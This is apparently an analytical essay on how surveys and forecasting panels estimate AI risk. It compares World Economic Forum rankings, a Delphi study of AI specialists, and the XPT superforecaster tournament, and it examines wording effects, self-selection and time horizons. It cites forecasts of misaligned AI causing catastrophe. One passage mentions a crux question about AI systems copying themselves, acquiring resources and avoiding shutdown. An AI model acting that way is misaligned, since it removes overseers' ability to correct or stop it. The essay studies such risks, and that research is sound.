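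The first median is 600,000 times the second. Asking for a percentage probably raises estimates, since few people think of typing 0.00001%, while giving examples of rare events may lower them. Because the team changed both at once, it is unclear from the result which change mattered more, or whether either median is right. Most of the respondents probably had no settled estimate to report.

A survey at Harvard raises similar doubts about preset answer ranges. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted the first of the researchers' extinction questions for people attending a talk by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI threatens humanity with extinction. They asked respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and replaced the blank box with seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Before the talk, the median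 answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was the 40% to 60% range. Kestin and Soares list several possible reasons why this differs from the researchers' 5%, including the self-selected audience, the new wording, the ranges and AI's progress since 2023.

The ranges offered could matter a lot, because only two of the seven are below 20%. If people chose ranges at random, their average would be 50%, counting each range at its midpoint, and 57% of them would choose a range starting at 40% or higher. The audience's figures were 50.5% and 57%. They may not have answered at random, since people who attend such a talk are likely to be worried, and a wide spread of sincere opinions would look the same. But offering several more ranges below 5% might well have lowered the median.

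The public's answers shifted far more than the researchers' did, which fits Fox and Clemen's finding that knowledge reduces the bias. The two shifts are not directly comparable, though, because one test changed the answer format and the other changed the event. Most GRPS respondents are not AI specialists, so their ratings of AI are probably more sensitive to wording than the researchers' estimates were.

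### Does the wording matter if AI still ranks 5th?

One objection is that AI ranks 5th over ten years despite being vaguely defined and overlapping with many other items. The definition is also the same for both horizons, so it can't by itself explain why AI ranks 25 places lower over two years.

The expected rise in severity between the two-year and ten-year horizons seems robust. It appears whether the item is worded "frontier technologies" or "AI technologies", and it predates both the separate AI item and ChatGPT. BRINK's *Longer-Term Risks Dominated by Technological and Environmental Concerns*, an article on the 2023 edition, reports that frontier technologies' severity score was 35.9% higher over ten years than over two, the largest percentage increase of any risk. For AI alone in the 2026 edition, the increase is 51%.

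The wording does not force AI into a low place over two years either. The AI item ranks 30th in the GRPS, but the World Economic Forum also asks more than 11,000 executives in 116 economies to choose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years, from a very similar list in which the item has practically the same name. AI made the top five in 20 economies and came first in three, including Germany. If the top-five places were spread evenly over the 34 risks, each risk would appear in about 17 economies, so AI did slightly better than average.

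The objection is weaker for AI's exact rank. The crime item rose 16 places in the ten-year ranking when cybercrime was added to its definition and fell 14 when cybercrime was removed. AI's ten-year rank has been stable for three editions, but its definition has been too, so the stable rank doesn't show where AI would have placed under a different definition.

The 5th-place ranking also doesn't show what the panel fears. When AI ranked 6th in the 2024 edition, the World Economic Forum thought this probably reflected the "possible systemic or even existential nature" of the risks. But a respondent worried about mass unemployment could have given the same score. Because the definition doesn't list any harms, respondents may also have imagined different harms for each horizon, such as faulty chatbots by 2028 and uncontrollable machines by 2036. If so, some of the 25-place rise comes from respondents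 rating different dangers under the same name.

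## Who sits on the panels, and why specialists and forecasters disagree

A panel can be representative, knowledgeable or accurate, and having one of these qualities doesn't guarantee the others. A representative panel has the same make-up as a larger population, so its answers show what that population thinks. Members of a knowledgeable panel have studied the subject. Members of an accurate panel have made forecasts that came true about as often as they expected. A random sample of adults can be representative but know very little about AI, and a computer scientist may know a lot about AI without ever having made a forecast that anyone checked.

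### Who answers the generalist surveys

The World Economic Forum recruits its respondents from its own network of decision-makers and academics. Of the 1,302 people in the 2026 survey, 38% worked in business, 24% in academia, 13% in civil society, 10% in international organisations and 10% in government. About 9% of the world's people live in Europe, but 37% of respondents came from there, and another 19% came from North America. Just over half were 50 or older, and 11% were under 30.

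This panel doesn't represent the world's population. It doesn't strictly represent the world's decision-makers either, because the Forum doesn't sample them at random from a complete list. Most of its members don't specialise in AI. *Too Big to Ignore* (Garschagen, Wood and colleagues, 2020) reports that 13% of respondents to the Forum's 2020 edition gave technology as their area of expertise, about half as many as gave economics.

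AXA's experts are a narrower group. According to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), 82% of the 3,595 worked at AXA, mainly in risk management, and the other 18% came from its professional networks, mainly in financial services. They are used to weighing risks, but most share an employer, so their answers are probably less independent than the panel's size suggests.

AXA's survey of 23,000 members of the public comes closest to being representative, because Ipsos matched its sample in each of 18 countries to the population by age, gender and occupation. But Belgium and China each supplied 1,000 people, so without reweighting, the two countries count equally in the combined result despite China's far larger population.

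### Would other people have ranked AI differently?

The World Economic Forum gives every respondent equal weight, so its business respondents together count about four times as much as its government ones. This affects the ranking only if the groups disagree. In the ten-year ranking, adjacent risks differ by about 0.05 points on average. If every government respondent rated AI one point higher, the panel's average score for AI would rise by about 0.1, moving it up roughly two places. The same change among business respondents would raise the average by 0.38 and move AI up seven or eight places.

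The groups mostly agree, according to the World Economic Forum. Over a two-year horizon, all see geoeconomic confrontation and misinformation as key risks, though government and business respondents worry more than others about an economic downturn, and younger respondents are more concerned about misinformation than about geoeconomic confrontation. Over ten years, environmental risks remain the top priorities for every profession and age group. Academics rank armed conflict 10th, only two places above its overall rank, and people in government rank the concentration of strategic resources 10th, one place above its overall rank. The largest difference the Forum mentions is over biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards, which the 139 respondents under 30 rank 10th and the whole panel ranks 20th. The Forum does not single out any difference over AI.

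In 2020, Garschagen and colleagues made a broader comparison between the Forum's results and a survey of more than 220 scientists by Future Earth, an international network of sustainability researchers. The survey had used the same 30 risks and likelihood scale. Both panels put environmental risks at the top, but the scientists considered global risks more likely overall.

The scientists also seemed to expect more severe impacts, but this comparison is less reliable. The top impact score, 5, meant "catastrophic" in the Forum's survey but only "severe" in Future Earth's, so the scientists may have given it more readily. When Garschagen and colleagues counted the scientists' 5s as 4s, the scientists' average was still slightly higher than the Forum's.

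The paper contrasts scientists with business leaders, but business leaders made up only 38% of the Forum's panel. Garschagen and colleagues therefore also looked at separate figures for business respondents from the previous year's edition. These respondents rated both likelihood and impact lower than others who answered the same questions. Profession thus seems to affect how worried people are about risks in general more than how they rank them. A panel with fewer executives would probably have produced higher scores but a similar ranking.

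The Forum's mix of professions has also been fairly stable. Business had a 38% share in both the 2020 and 2026 editions, while academia's share rose from 21% to 24% and government's fell from 15% to 10%. These changes are too small to account for large moves in AI's rank. But neither panel in the 2020 comparison can show what AI specialists think, since only 4% of Future Earth's scientists worked in technology.

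### The Delphi study of AI specialists

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, chose panelists for their knowledge of AI. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, each with at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. Respondents included AI researchers, policy advisers and technologists.

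The study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. In the first round, respondents rated risks and could explain their answers. In the second and third, they saw charts of everyone's ratings, read the anonymous explanations, and could then revise their own answers. Of the 272 respondents, 214 completed all three rounds.

The list had 24 AI risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Respondents rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who put 15 points on "catastrophic" was giving that outcome a 15% chance. Saeri and colleagues then averaged these figures across the panel.

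They defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy, rights or privacy. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

Respondents did the exercise for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

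| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through skills such as deception, hacking or weapons design, whether someone misuses them or the AI itself goes wrong. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance, and five had at least a 10% chance: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

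The panel considered the public and users of AI most vulnerable to these risks, but gave most of the responsibility for dealing with them to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

Adding these probabilities up would be a mistake, because the risks overlap and are likely to rise and fall together. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If 18 separate risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring that it is high.

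The order of the top risks is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) overlap. The five risks with the highest average severity all score between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

The makeup of the panel is a more serious problem. Saeri and colleagues could track responses to 826 invitations, and only 163 of those people (20%) completed the survey. They also recruited through targeted outreach and a public self-nomination form. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other specialists, and that respondents may be especially worried about their own fields, which were the only ones they rated. The panel also had no record of accurate forecasting, but Saeri and colleagues think general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart.

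Respondents rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, but all of them chose three top concerns from the full list, which allows a partial check on the effect of restricting the ratings. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8% and power centralisation second with 23.5%, so these two risks worried the wider panel too. Other risks ranked very differently on the two measures. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, for example, ranked 8th among top concerns but only 20th by severity.

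### Specialists and superforecasters in the XPT

The Delphi study compared AI risks only with one another, so it can't show how AI ranks against risks such as war or pandemics. The XPT covered several kinds of catastrophe and compared two types of panel. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future".

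Participants worked in teams, made their own forecasts, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. These are the two groups' median estimates for AI:

| Event caused by AI | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
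| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters' estimate. For a catastrophe by 2100, it was less than six times as high, and for extinction by 2100, about eight times as high.

Participants with low estimates pointed out that killing all but 5,000 people would be hard, because some people live on remote islands or in isolated tribes that an AI would have little reason to hunt down. They also argued that progress in AI had repeatedly been slower than enthusiasts predicted, and that existing methods might never lead to human-level AI. Those with high estimates stressed how quickly AI was improving and expected people to hand it control of critical systems because that would be more efficient.

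Superforecasters ranked AI above or below nuclear weapons depending on how much harm they were asked about. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost double their figure for AI, but they thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both they and the specialists gave the largest share to AI. That choice would be consistent with the superforecasters' forecasts if they thought work on AI risk was less likely to be well funded already.

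*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, yet neither side materially changed the other's views. One possible reason is that the discussion covered 59 questions, so few people had time to pursue the disagreement about AI properly.

### Putting the two sides in one room

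The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) reports the results, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives a longer version.

The 22 participants were 11 "concerned" specialists and 11 "sceptics", of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity) by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. This gap is much larger than the XPT's because the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, so it doesn't show how far specialists and superforecasters typically differ.

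Besides exchanging arguments, the two sides looked for cruxes, which are questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the two sides expected learning the answer to narrow their gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one point, or 5%.

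Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project. They were much closer on a broader question about whether AI would cause severe harm in the next thousand years, which included a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics evidently thought that AI could do severe harm eventually, but mainly doubted that it would destroy humanity, or come close to it, within this century.

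The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy specialists and superforecasters regularly forecast the progress and effects of AI. In the first results, from late 2025, specialists and superforecasters differed little on most questions, and where they differed, the specialists usually expected faster progress. The questions were mostly about AI's capabilities and use over the next few years, so the two groups may still disagree deeply about catastrophe.

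### Why one panel's 21.5% and another's 0.35% may not conflict

Judging by their estimates, the two panels of AI specialists seem to disagree with each other even more than specialists disagree with superforecasters. The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, 61 times the 0.35% that the XPT's specialists gave AI as a whole.

Much of this gap could come from the studies' different definitions of a catastrophe. The XPT's threshold was about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's was one million. An event that killed no one could also qualify in the Delphi study if it caused more than $100 billion in financial losses. That is about a thousandth of annual world output, and a bad cyberattack or a market crash could conceivably cause losses that large.

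Suppose that each tenfold increase in an AI disaster's death toll makes it less likely by the same factor. The two death thresholds differ by 2.9 tenfold steps, so the factor would have to be about four to turn 21.5% into 0.35%. Nobody knows the real factor for AI, but four is plausible, and it would account for the entire gap even without the financial threshold.

The two studies also summarise their panels differently. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very worried people can raise substantially, while the XPT figures are medians, which such people barely affect. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the mean answer about extinction was more than three times the median. The Delphi panel also answered three years after the XPT panel, following major advances in AI. Because the studies differ in so many ways, their results are not evidence that one group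 of specialists is more alarmist than the other.

Thresholds also help reconcile the Delphi study with the GRPS. The Forum asks about harm on a global scale, so a respondent could reasonably rate a $100 billion loss as a 2 or 3 out of 7, even though the Delphi study counts it as a catastrophe. The same person could therefore give AI a 20% chance of causing a "catastrophe" within five years and still contribute to its ranking of 30th over two years.

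Within the XPT, by contrast, thresholds can't explain the gap, because specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time. The specialists' median estimates for 2100 were still six to eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

### Do the specialists simply know more?

Specialists may give higher estimates because they understand AI better. In that case, superforecasters should become more worried after specialists explain their reasons, and specialists should be better at forecasting AI's near future. People who know more about AI should also generally be more worried than people who know less.

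The first prediction failed in both the XPT and the adversarial collaboration. The second also has little support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Short-run accuracy also did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Karger and colleagues found that the participants most convinced of AI's dangers made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If they had been drawing on superior knowledge of the technology, one would expect it to show up in their short-range forecasts too.

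Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard bears on the third prediction. Before Soares's talk on the danger of extinction, people who had read a lot about the subject gave about the same estimates as people who had read little. After the talk, 60% of the 15 people with little prior knowledge raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs.

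These groups are small, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. But the result suggests that arguments can change newcomers' views a lot while having little effect on people who have already heard them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments raised at the event. People who had followed the XPT's discussions for four months were no longer newcomers, which may be why more explanation made so little difference.

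*Climate Action Failure Highlighted as Leading Global Risk* (Wynes, Garard, Fajardo and colleagues, 2022) provides similar evidence from another field. It analysed a later Future Earth survey in which environmental experts were overrepresented. Expertise did not significantly predict how highly scientists rated environmental risks, after allowing for the wealth of the country where each respondent lived. Climate change has been in the news for decades, though, so scientists in other fields probably know more about it than most superforecasters knew about AI in 2022.

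Knowledge seems to account for part of the gap. After the XPT, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. This narrowed the specialists' median from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

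The organisers also asked about transformative AI, which they defined as AI that makes the world economy at least 15% larger in one year than in any year before. Assuming such AI arrives, the superforecasters again gave 1% and the specialists only 3%. Doubts about whether it will arrive therefore seem to explain about half of the original difference on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the difference between nine and three is the same as between three and one. The evidence is rough, because fewer than 25 specialists answered and the definitions of extinction differed slightly between the questions.

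Those doubts were partly about matters of fact, and a superforecaster who thought in 2022 that existing methods were a dead end would now have good reason to reconsider. But even people who assumed the same technology gave estimates that differed severalfold, so learning about the current state of AI wouldn't necessarily make them agree.

### How much could self-selection explain?

People choose whether to study AI risk and whether to answer surveys about it, and both choices could fill a specialist panel with worried people. In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats catastrophic AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the two groups differed in social circles as well as knowledge.

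The Delphi study's low response rate allows a rough calculation of how much the second choice could matter. If the 20% who completed the survey gave dangerous capabilities an average of 21.5%, and the 80% who didn't would have said 5%, the average for everyone invited would be 8.3%, which is below the 10% line. Self-selection could therefore have a large effect on the headline result. But the response rate alone can't explain the gap between the two studies, because even if everyone who didn't respond would have said zero, the average would still be 4.3%, or 12 times the XPT specialists' median.

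The Harvard audience is an extreme case. Its members gave high estimates before the talk, regardless of how much they knew about the subject. Choosing to attend a talk about extinction seems to have indicated concern better than familiarity with the arguments did, although the unusual answer ranges may also have raised the estimates.

Self-selection can also lower estimates. Kestin and Soares note that AI researchers may underestimate AI's dangers because people who expect it to be dangerous are less likely to choose a career building it. Superforecasters are selected too, mainly for their accuracy on questions about politics and economics over months or years. Dramatic change is rare in those questions, so forecasters who expect things to stay much the same usually do well. That habit could make them too sceptical about an unprecedented technology.

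Many specialists took up AI risk because they already considered it serious. This self-selection explains why concern and expertise so often go together, even though the Harvard audience's concern didn't depend on how much they knew. It also doesn't show which group is right, since the specialists may have had good reasons for their concern. Nor does it explain why the two groups still disagree after hearing each other's reasons.

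### Starting assumptions about unprecedented events

No AI system has ever killed a tenth of humanity, so forecasters have no past cases to count and must decide what to compare AI with. One forecaster may start from the many technologies that people feared and civilisation survived, and conclude that the chance of such a catastrophe is tiny unless there is very strong evidence otherwise. Another may start from the fact that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and think that anyone building something more intelligent than humans should have to prove that it is safe.

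Such starting points can still affect people's estimates after they have seen a lot of evidence. Suppose one person starts with a 20% chance of catastrophe and another with 0.1%. Both then learn something that is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. By the rules of probability, the first person should move to 43% and the second to 0.3%, so they remain far apart even though both have responded correctly to the same evidence. To raise the second person's estimate from 0.1% to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 250 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe.

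*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests another way people can agree on the facts but give different numbers. Its example is a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that may or may not have one. The evidence shows that the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6, but it could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance, more than randomness, is the main source of uncertainty about AI risk. If sceptics tend to report something like the first figure and concerned people something like the second, their estimates will differ even when they know the same things.

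Different assumptions best explain the results of the adversarial collaboration. If the two sides had mainly disagreed about what AI would do in the next few years, they should have expected events before 2030 to settle much of the argument. But the answer to one of their best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between them. They also came much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, which is hard to explain if the sceptics knew too little about AI to see why anyone would worry. Self-selection could produce the same pattern, but only by sorting people with different assumptions into different groups, so those assumptions would still be the cause of the disagreement.

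Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering interpretation. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, when they should have learned something from the disagreement of other intelligent, well-informed people. They may have felt free to do this because nobody could check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to embarrass them. This would explain why the strongest believers in AI risk were extreme only in their long-range forecasts. These believers also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

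That finding concerns the most worried participants, but sceptics could just as easily dismiss evidence that challenges a low estimate. A better test would recruit people with no stake in the question, randomly assign some of them to study AI in depth, and have both sides present their case. If those who studied AI ended up clearly more worried than the rest, that would be evidence that knowledge explains more of the disagreement than suggested here. It would seem to explain less if they ended up as divided as the specialists and superforecasters, with each person's final estimate depending mostly on their initial one. The Harvard survey is a small step towards such a test, but its audience chose to attend, and the only speaker was a committed advocate of one side.

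## How the time horizon changes the ranking

AI ranks 30th among risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, which the World Economic Forum says is the largest rise of any item in the 2026 edition. Biodiversity loss climbs 24 places, from 26th to 2nd, and critical change to Earth systems climbs 21 places to 3rd. Geoeconomic confrontation falls 18 places. The same panel rated the same items on the same scale, so either respondents expect the world to change between 2028 and 2036, or they answer questions about the distant future differently.

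### What a longer period does by itself

A risk's hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate is h every year, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. The probability that the event happens within T years is therefore:

P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

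A risk with a hazard of 1% a year has a 2.0% chance of occurring within two years and a 9.6% chance within ten. A risk with twice the hazard is more likely over any period, so a longer horizon raises both probabilities without changing their order. A risk can overtake others only if its hazard grows, as in the last row of this invented example.

| Yearly hazard | Over two years | Over ten years |
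|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 2%, constant | 4.0% | 18.3% |
| 0.2% at first, growing by half each year | 0.5% | 20.7% |

The one exception is when people rank risks by expected loss and count only the first event. A common event is almost certain to happen within a few years, so a longer period adds little to its probability, while a rare event's probability keeps rising. A rare disaster can then overtake a common minor event even though both hazards are constant. This effect doesn't seem to have much influence on the World Economic Forum's list. Earthquakes and volcanic eruptions are rare, sometimes severe and about as likely in one year as in the next, but the Forum's item for such disasters ranks 32nd over two years and last over ten.

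The formula also holds only if respondents consider the whole period. Ten years include the first two, so the total harm expected over ten years can't be smaller than the harm expected over two. Yet the World Economic Forum reports that geoeconomic confrontation is the only risk that scores lower over ten years than over two. Many respondents probably rated how bad things would be around 2036 instead of adding up the decade. A risk whose yearly probability and severity stay constant would then get the same score for both horizons. AI's score rises by 1.78 points, so if the answers reflect what respondents believe, they expect AI to become more likely to do harm, or to do more harm when it goes wrong.

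### A hazard that depends on what AI can do

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives estimates for three horizons, which can be used to calculate how the hazard changes. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its LEAP panel for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists considered two scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

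The median expert gave probabilities of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years with rapid progress. These figures imply the following average hazards, measured from mid-2026 to the end of each year.

| Implied yearly hazard | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

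The calculation is rough because it treats the panel's medians as one person's forecasts. But the differences between the columns are much larger than those within them. Until 2030, the hazard is about 12 times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. With rapid progress, the hazard hardly changes before 2050 and then halves.

Someone who accepts these figures but expects AI to remain an assistant for four years and then become far more capable would expect the hazard to jump at that point. They would put the chance of catastrophe at about 0.04% over two years and 1.4% over ten, or 40 times as high. With a constant hazard, the ten-year chance would be only five times the two-year chance.

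The hazard grows much less for smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050. If it happens, the median expert put the chance that it comes by 2031 at 25%, and by 2035 at 50%. Multiplying these figures gives a hazard of about 3% a year until 2031 and 5% a year for the next four years. Respondents who had such accidents in mind when rating the Forum's AI item would have little reason to score it much higher for 2036. The big rise in its score makes more sense if they were thinking of harms that only much more capable AI could cause.

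### When will that AI arrive?

AI's ten-year rank depends partly on when the panelists expect AI to reach a given level of ability. The Forum did not ask them this, and forecasts from 2026 differ by decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. It defines AGI as AI on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives only about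 a 20% chance by 2039, three years after the Forum's ten-year horizon ends.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are at the other extreme in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published on 10 November. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They also expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

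The two forecasts concern different events. The institute's definition requires most of a panel to recognise AGI, which could take a while, and sets a cost limit. But the AI that Lifland and colleagues describe has to beat top experts at virtually everything, a higher standard than the institute's, so one would expect it to arrive later. The definitions can hardly explain a gap of over twenty years between the forecasts.

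Timelines can also change quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported that its forecasters' timelines had barely moved. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave an even chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. Within three months the forecasters had changed their minds, mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The forecasters estimated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November.

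Larger groups have changed their forecasts too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey.

Recent AI progress supports earlier dates, because most groups of forecasters underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. LEAP's forecasts show the same tendency to underestimate. In spring 2026, its median expert expected that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. According to the Forecasting Research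 Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

A median of 2050 is probably too late, but we can't tell by how much from a few quarters of surprisingly fast progress, and no one has a track record of predicting AGI itself. The Forum's respondents answered in 2025, before any of the 2026 forecasts. Two respondents could have agreed completely about the dangers of highly capable AI and still given different ten-year scores because one expected it in 2030 and the other in 2050.

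### The same failure could do more damage later

AI's score could also rise because respondents expect each failure to do more harm. A faulty system that advises a few thousand people is a nuisance, but the same fault could be a global problem if hospitals, banks and armies all rely on the system. The World Economic Forum takes this view in its chapter on AI, where it expects militaries to depend increasingly on AI and warns of failures that spread from the labour market to households and politics.

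Other harms in that chapter accumulate gradually, such as a slow shift of power from people to machines. The hazard formula suits events that happen on a particular date, such as a war or a cyberattack, but not harms that are already under way and get a little worse each year. Biodiversity loss is the clearest example of a gradual harm. Its severity score worsens more than any other risk's between the two horizons, although AI climbs one more place in the ranking than it does. If respondents also see AI as a gradual harm, they can rank it 5th for 2036 without expecting a sudden disaster.

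### Do people answer distant questions differently?

Construal-level theory, developed by Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, offers another explanation. It proposes that people think more abstractly about things that are unlikely or distant in time, space or social relation. In a 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked people to imagine doing activities either tomorrow or next year. *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats* gives the example of moving into a new apartment. People who imagined moving next year more often thought of it as starting a new life, while those who imagined moving tomorrow thought of packing boxes.

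Respondents who pictured faulty chatbots for 2028 and uncontrollable machines for 2036 may have been thinking more abstractly about the later date. If so, they would have given AI a higher score for 2036 even if they had no view about how the technology would develop between the two dates.

The theory once seemed well supported. A 2015 meta-analysis found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstract thinking, but a 2024 reanalysis that corrected for publication bias put the effect close to zero. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test so far, with 11,775 participants in 78 laboratories.

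In the test of time, 2,941 people repeated the 1998 experiment, choosing between an abstract and a concrete description of each of 19 activities. Those who imagined the distant future chose the abstract description 9.41 times on average, and those who imagined the near future chose it 9.09 times. The difference is 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. The abstract descriptions also tended to sound more positive, and correcting for this raised the effect only to 0.12. Spatial distance and likelihood had no clear effect. Social distance had an effect opposite to the predicted one, but it disappeared after the same correction.

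*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the replication, defends the theory. It argues that many participants were inattentive or not tested in their native language, and that some translations and instructions were poor. Its reanalysis and new study both found an effect of distance in time. Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023), in *Association between abstraction level and time*, also found that people associate words about the future with abstract concepts. The association was largely absent for words about the past, so it may have more to do with the future than with distance.

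Distance in time may well have an effect, then, but probably a much smaller one than the original experiment suggested. If severity ratings for AI have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and abstract thinking raises them by as many standard deviations as distance raised abstraction in each experiment, the original effect would add about 1.4 points to AI's score, more than three-quarters of the actual rise, while the replication's would add only 0.12. Both assumptions are guesses, and the second is generous, because a more abstract idea of AI isn't necessarily a more alarming one.

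People may also be more pessimistic about the distant future in general, but pessimism that affected all risks equally would raise every score without changing the ranking. In the 2025 edition, 36% of the World Economic Forum's respondents expected a turbulent or stormy world over two years and 62% over ten. In the 2026 edition, the figures were 50% and 57%, so the gap shrank from 26 percentage points to 7. Yet AI climbed 25 places between the two-year and ten-year rankings in both editions. Its rise seems to reflect beliefs about AI more than general pessimism about the distant future.

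### Horizons that are too short or too long

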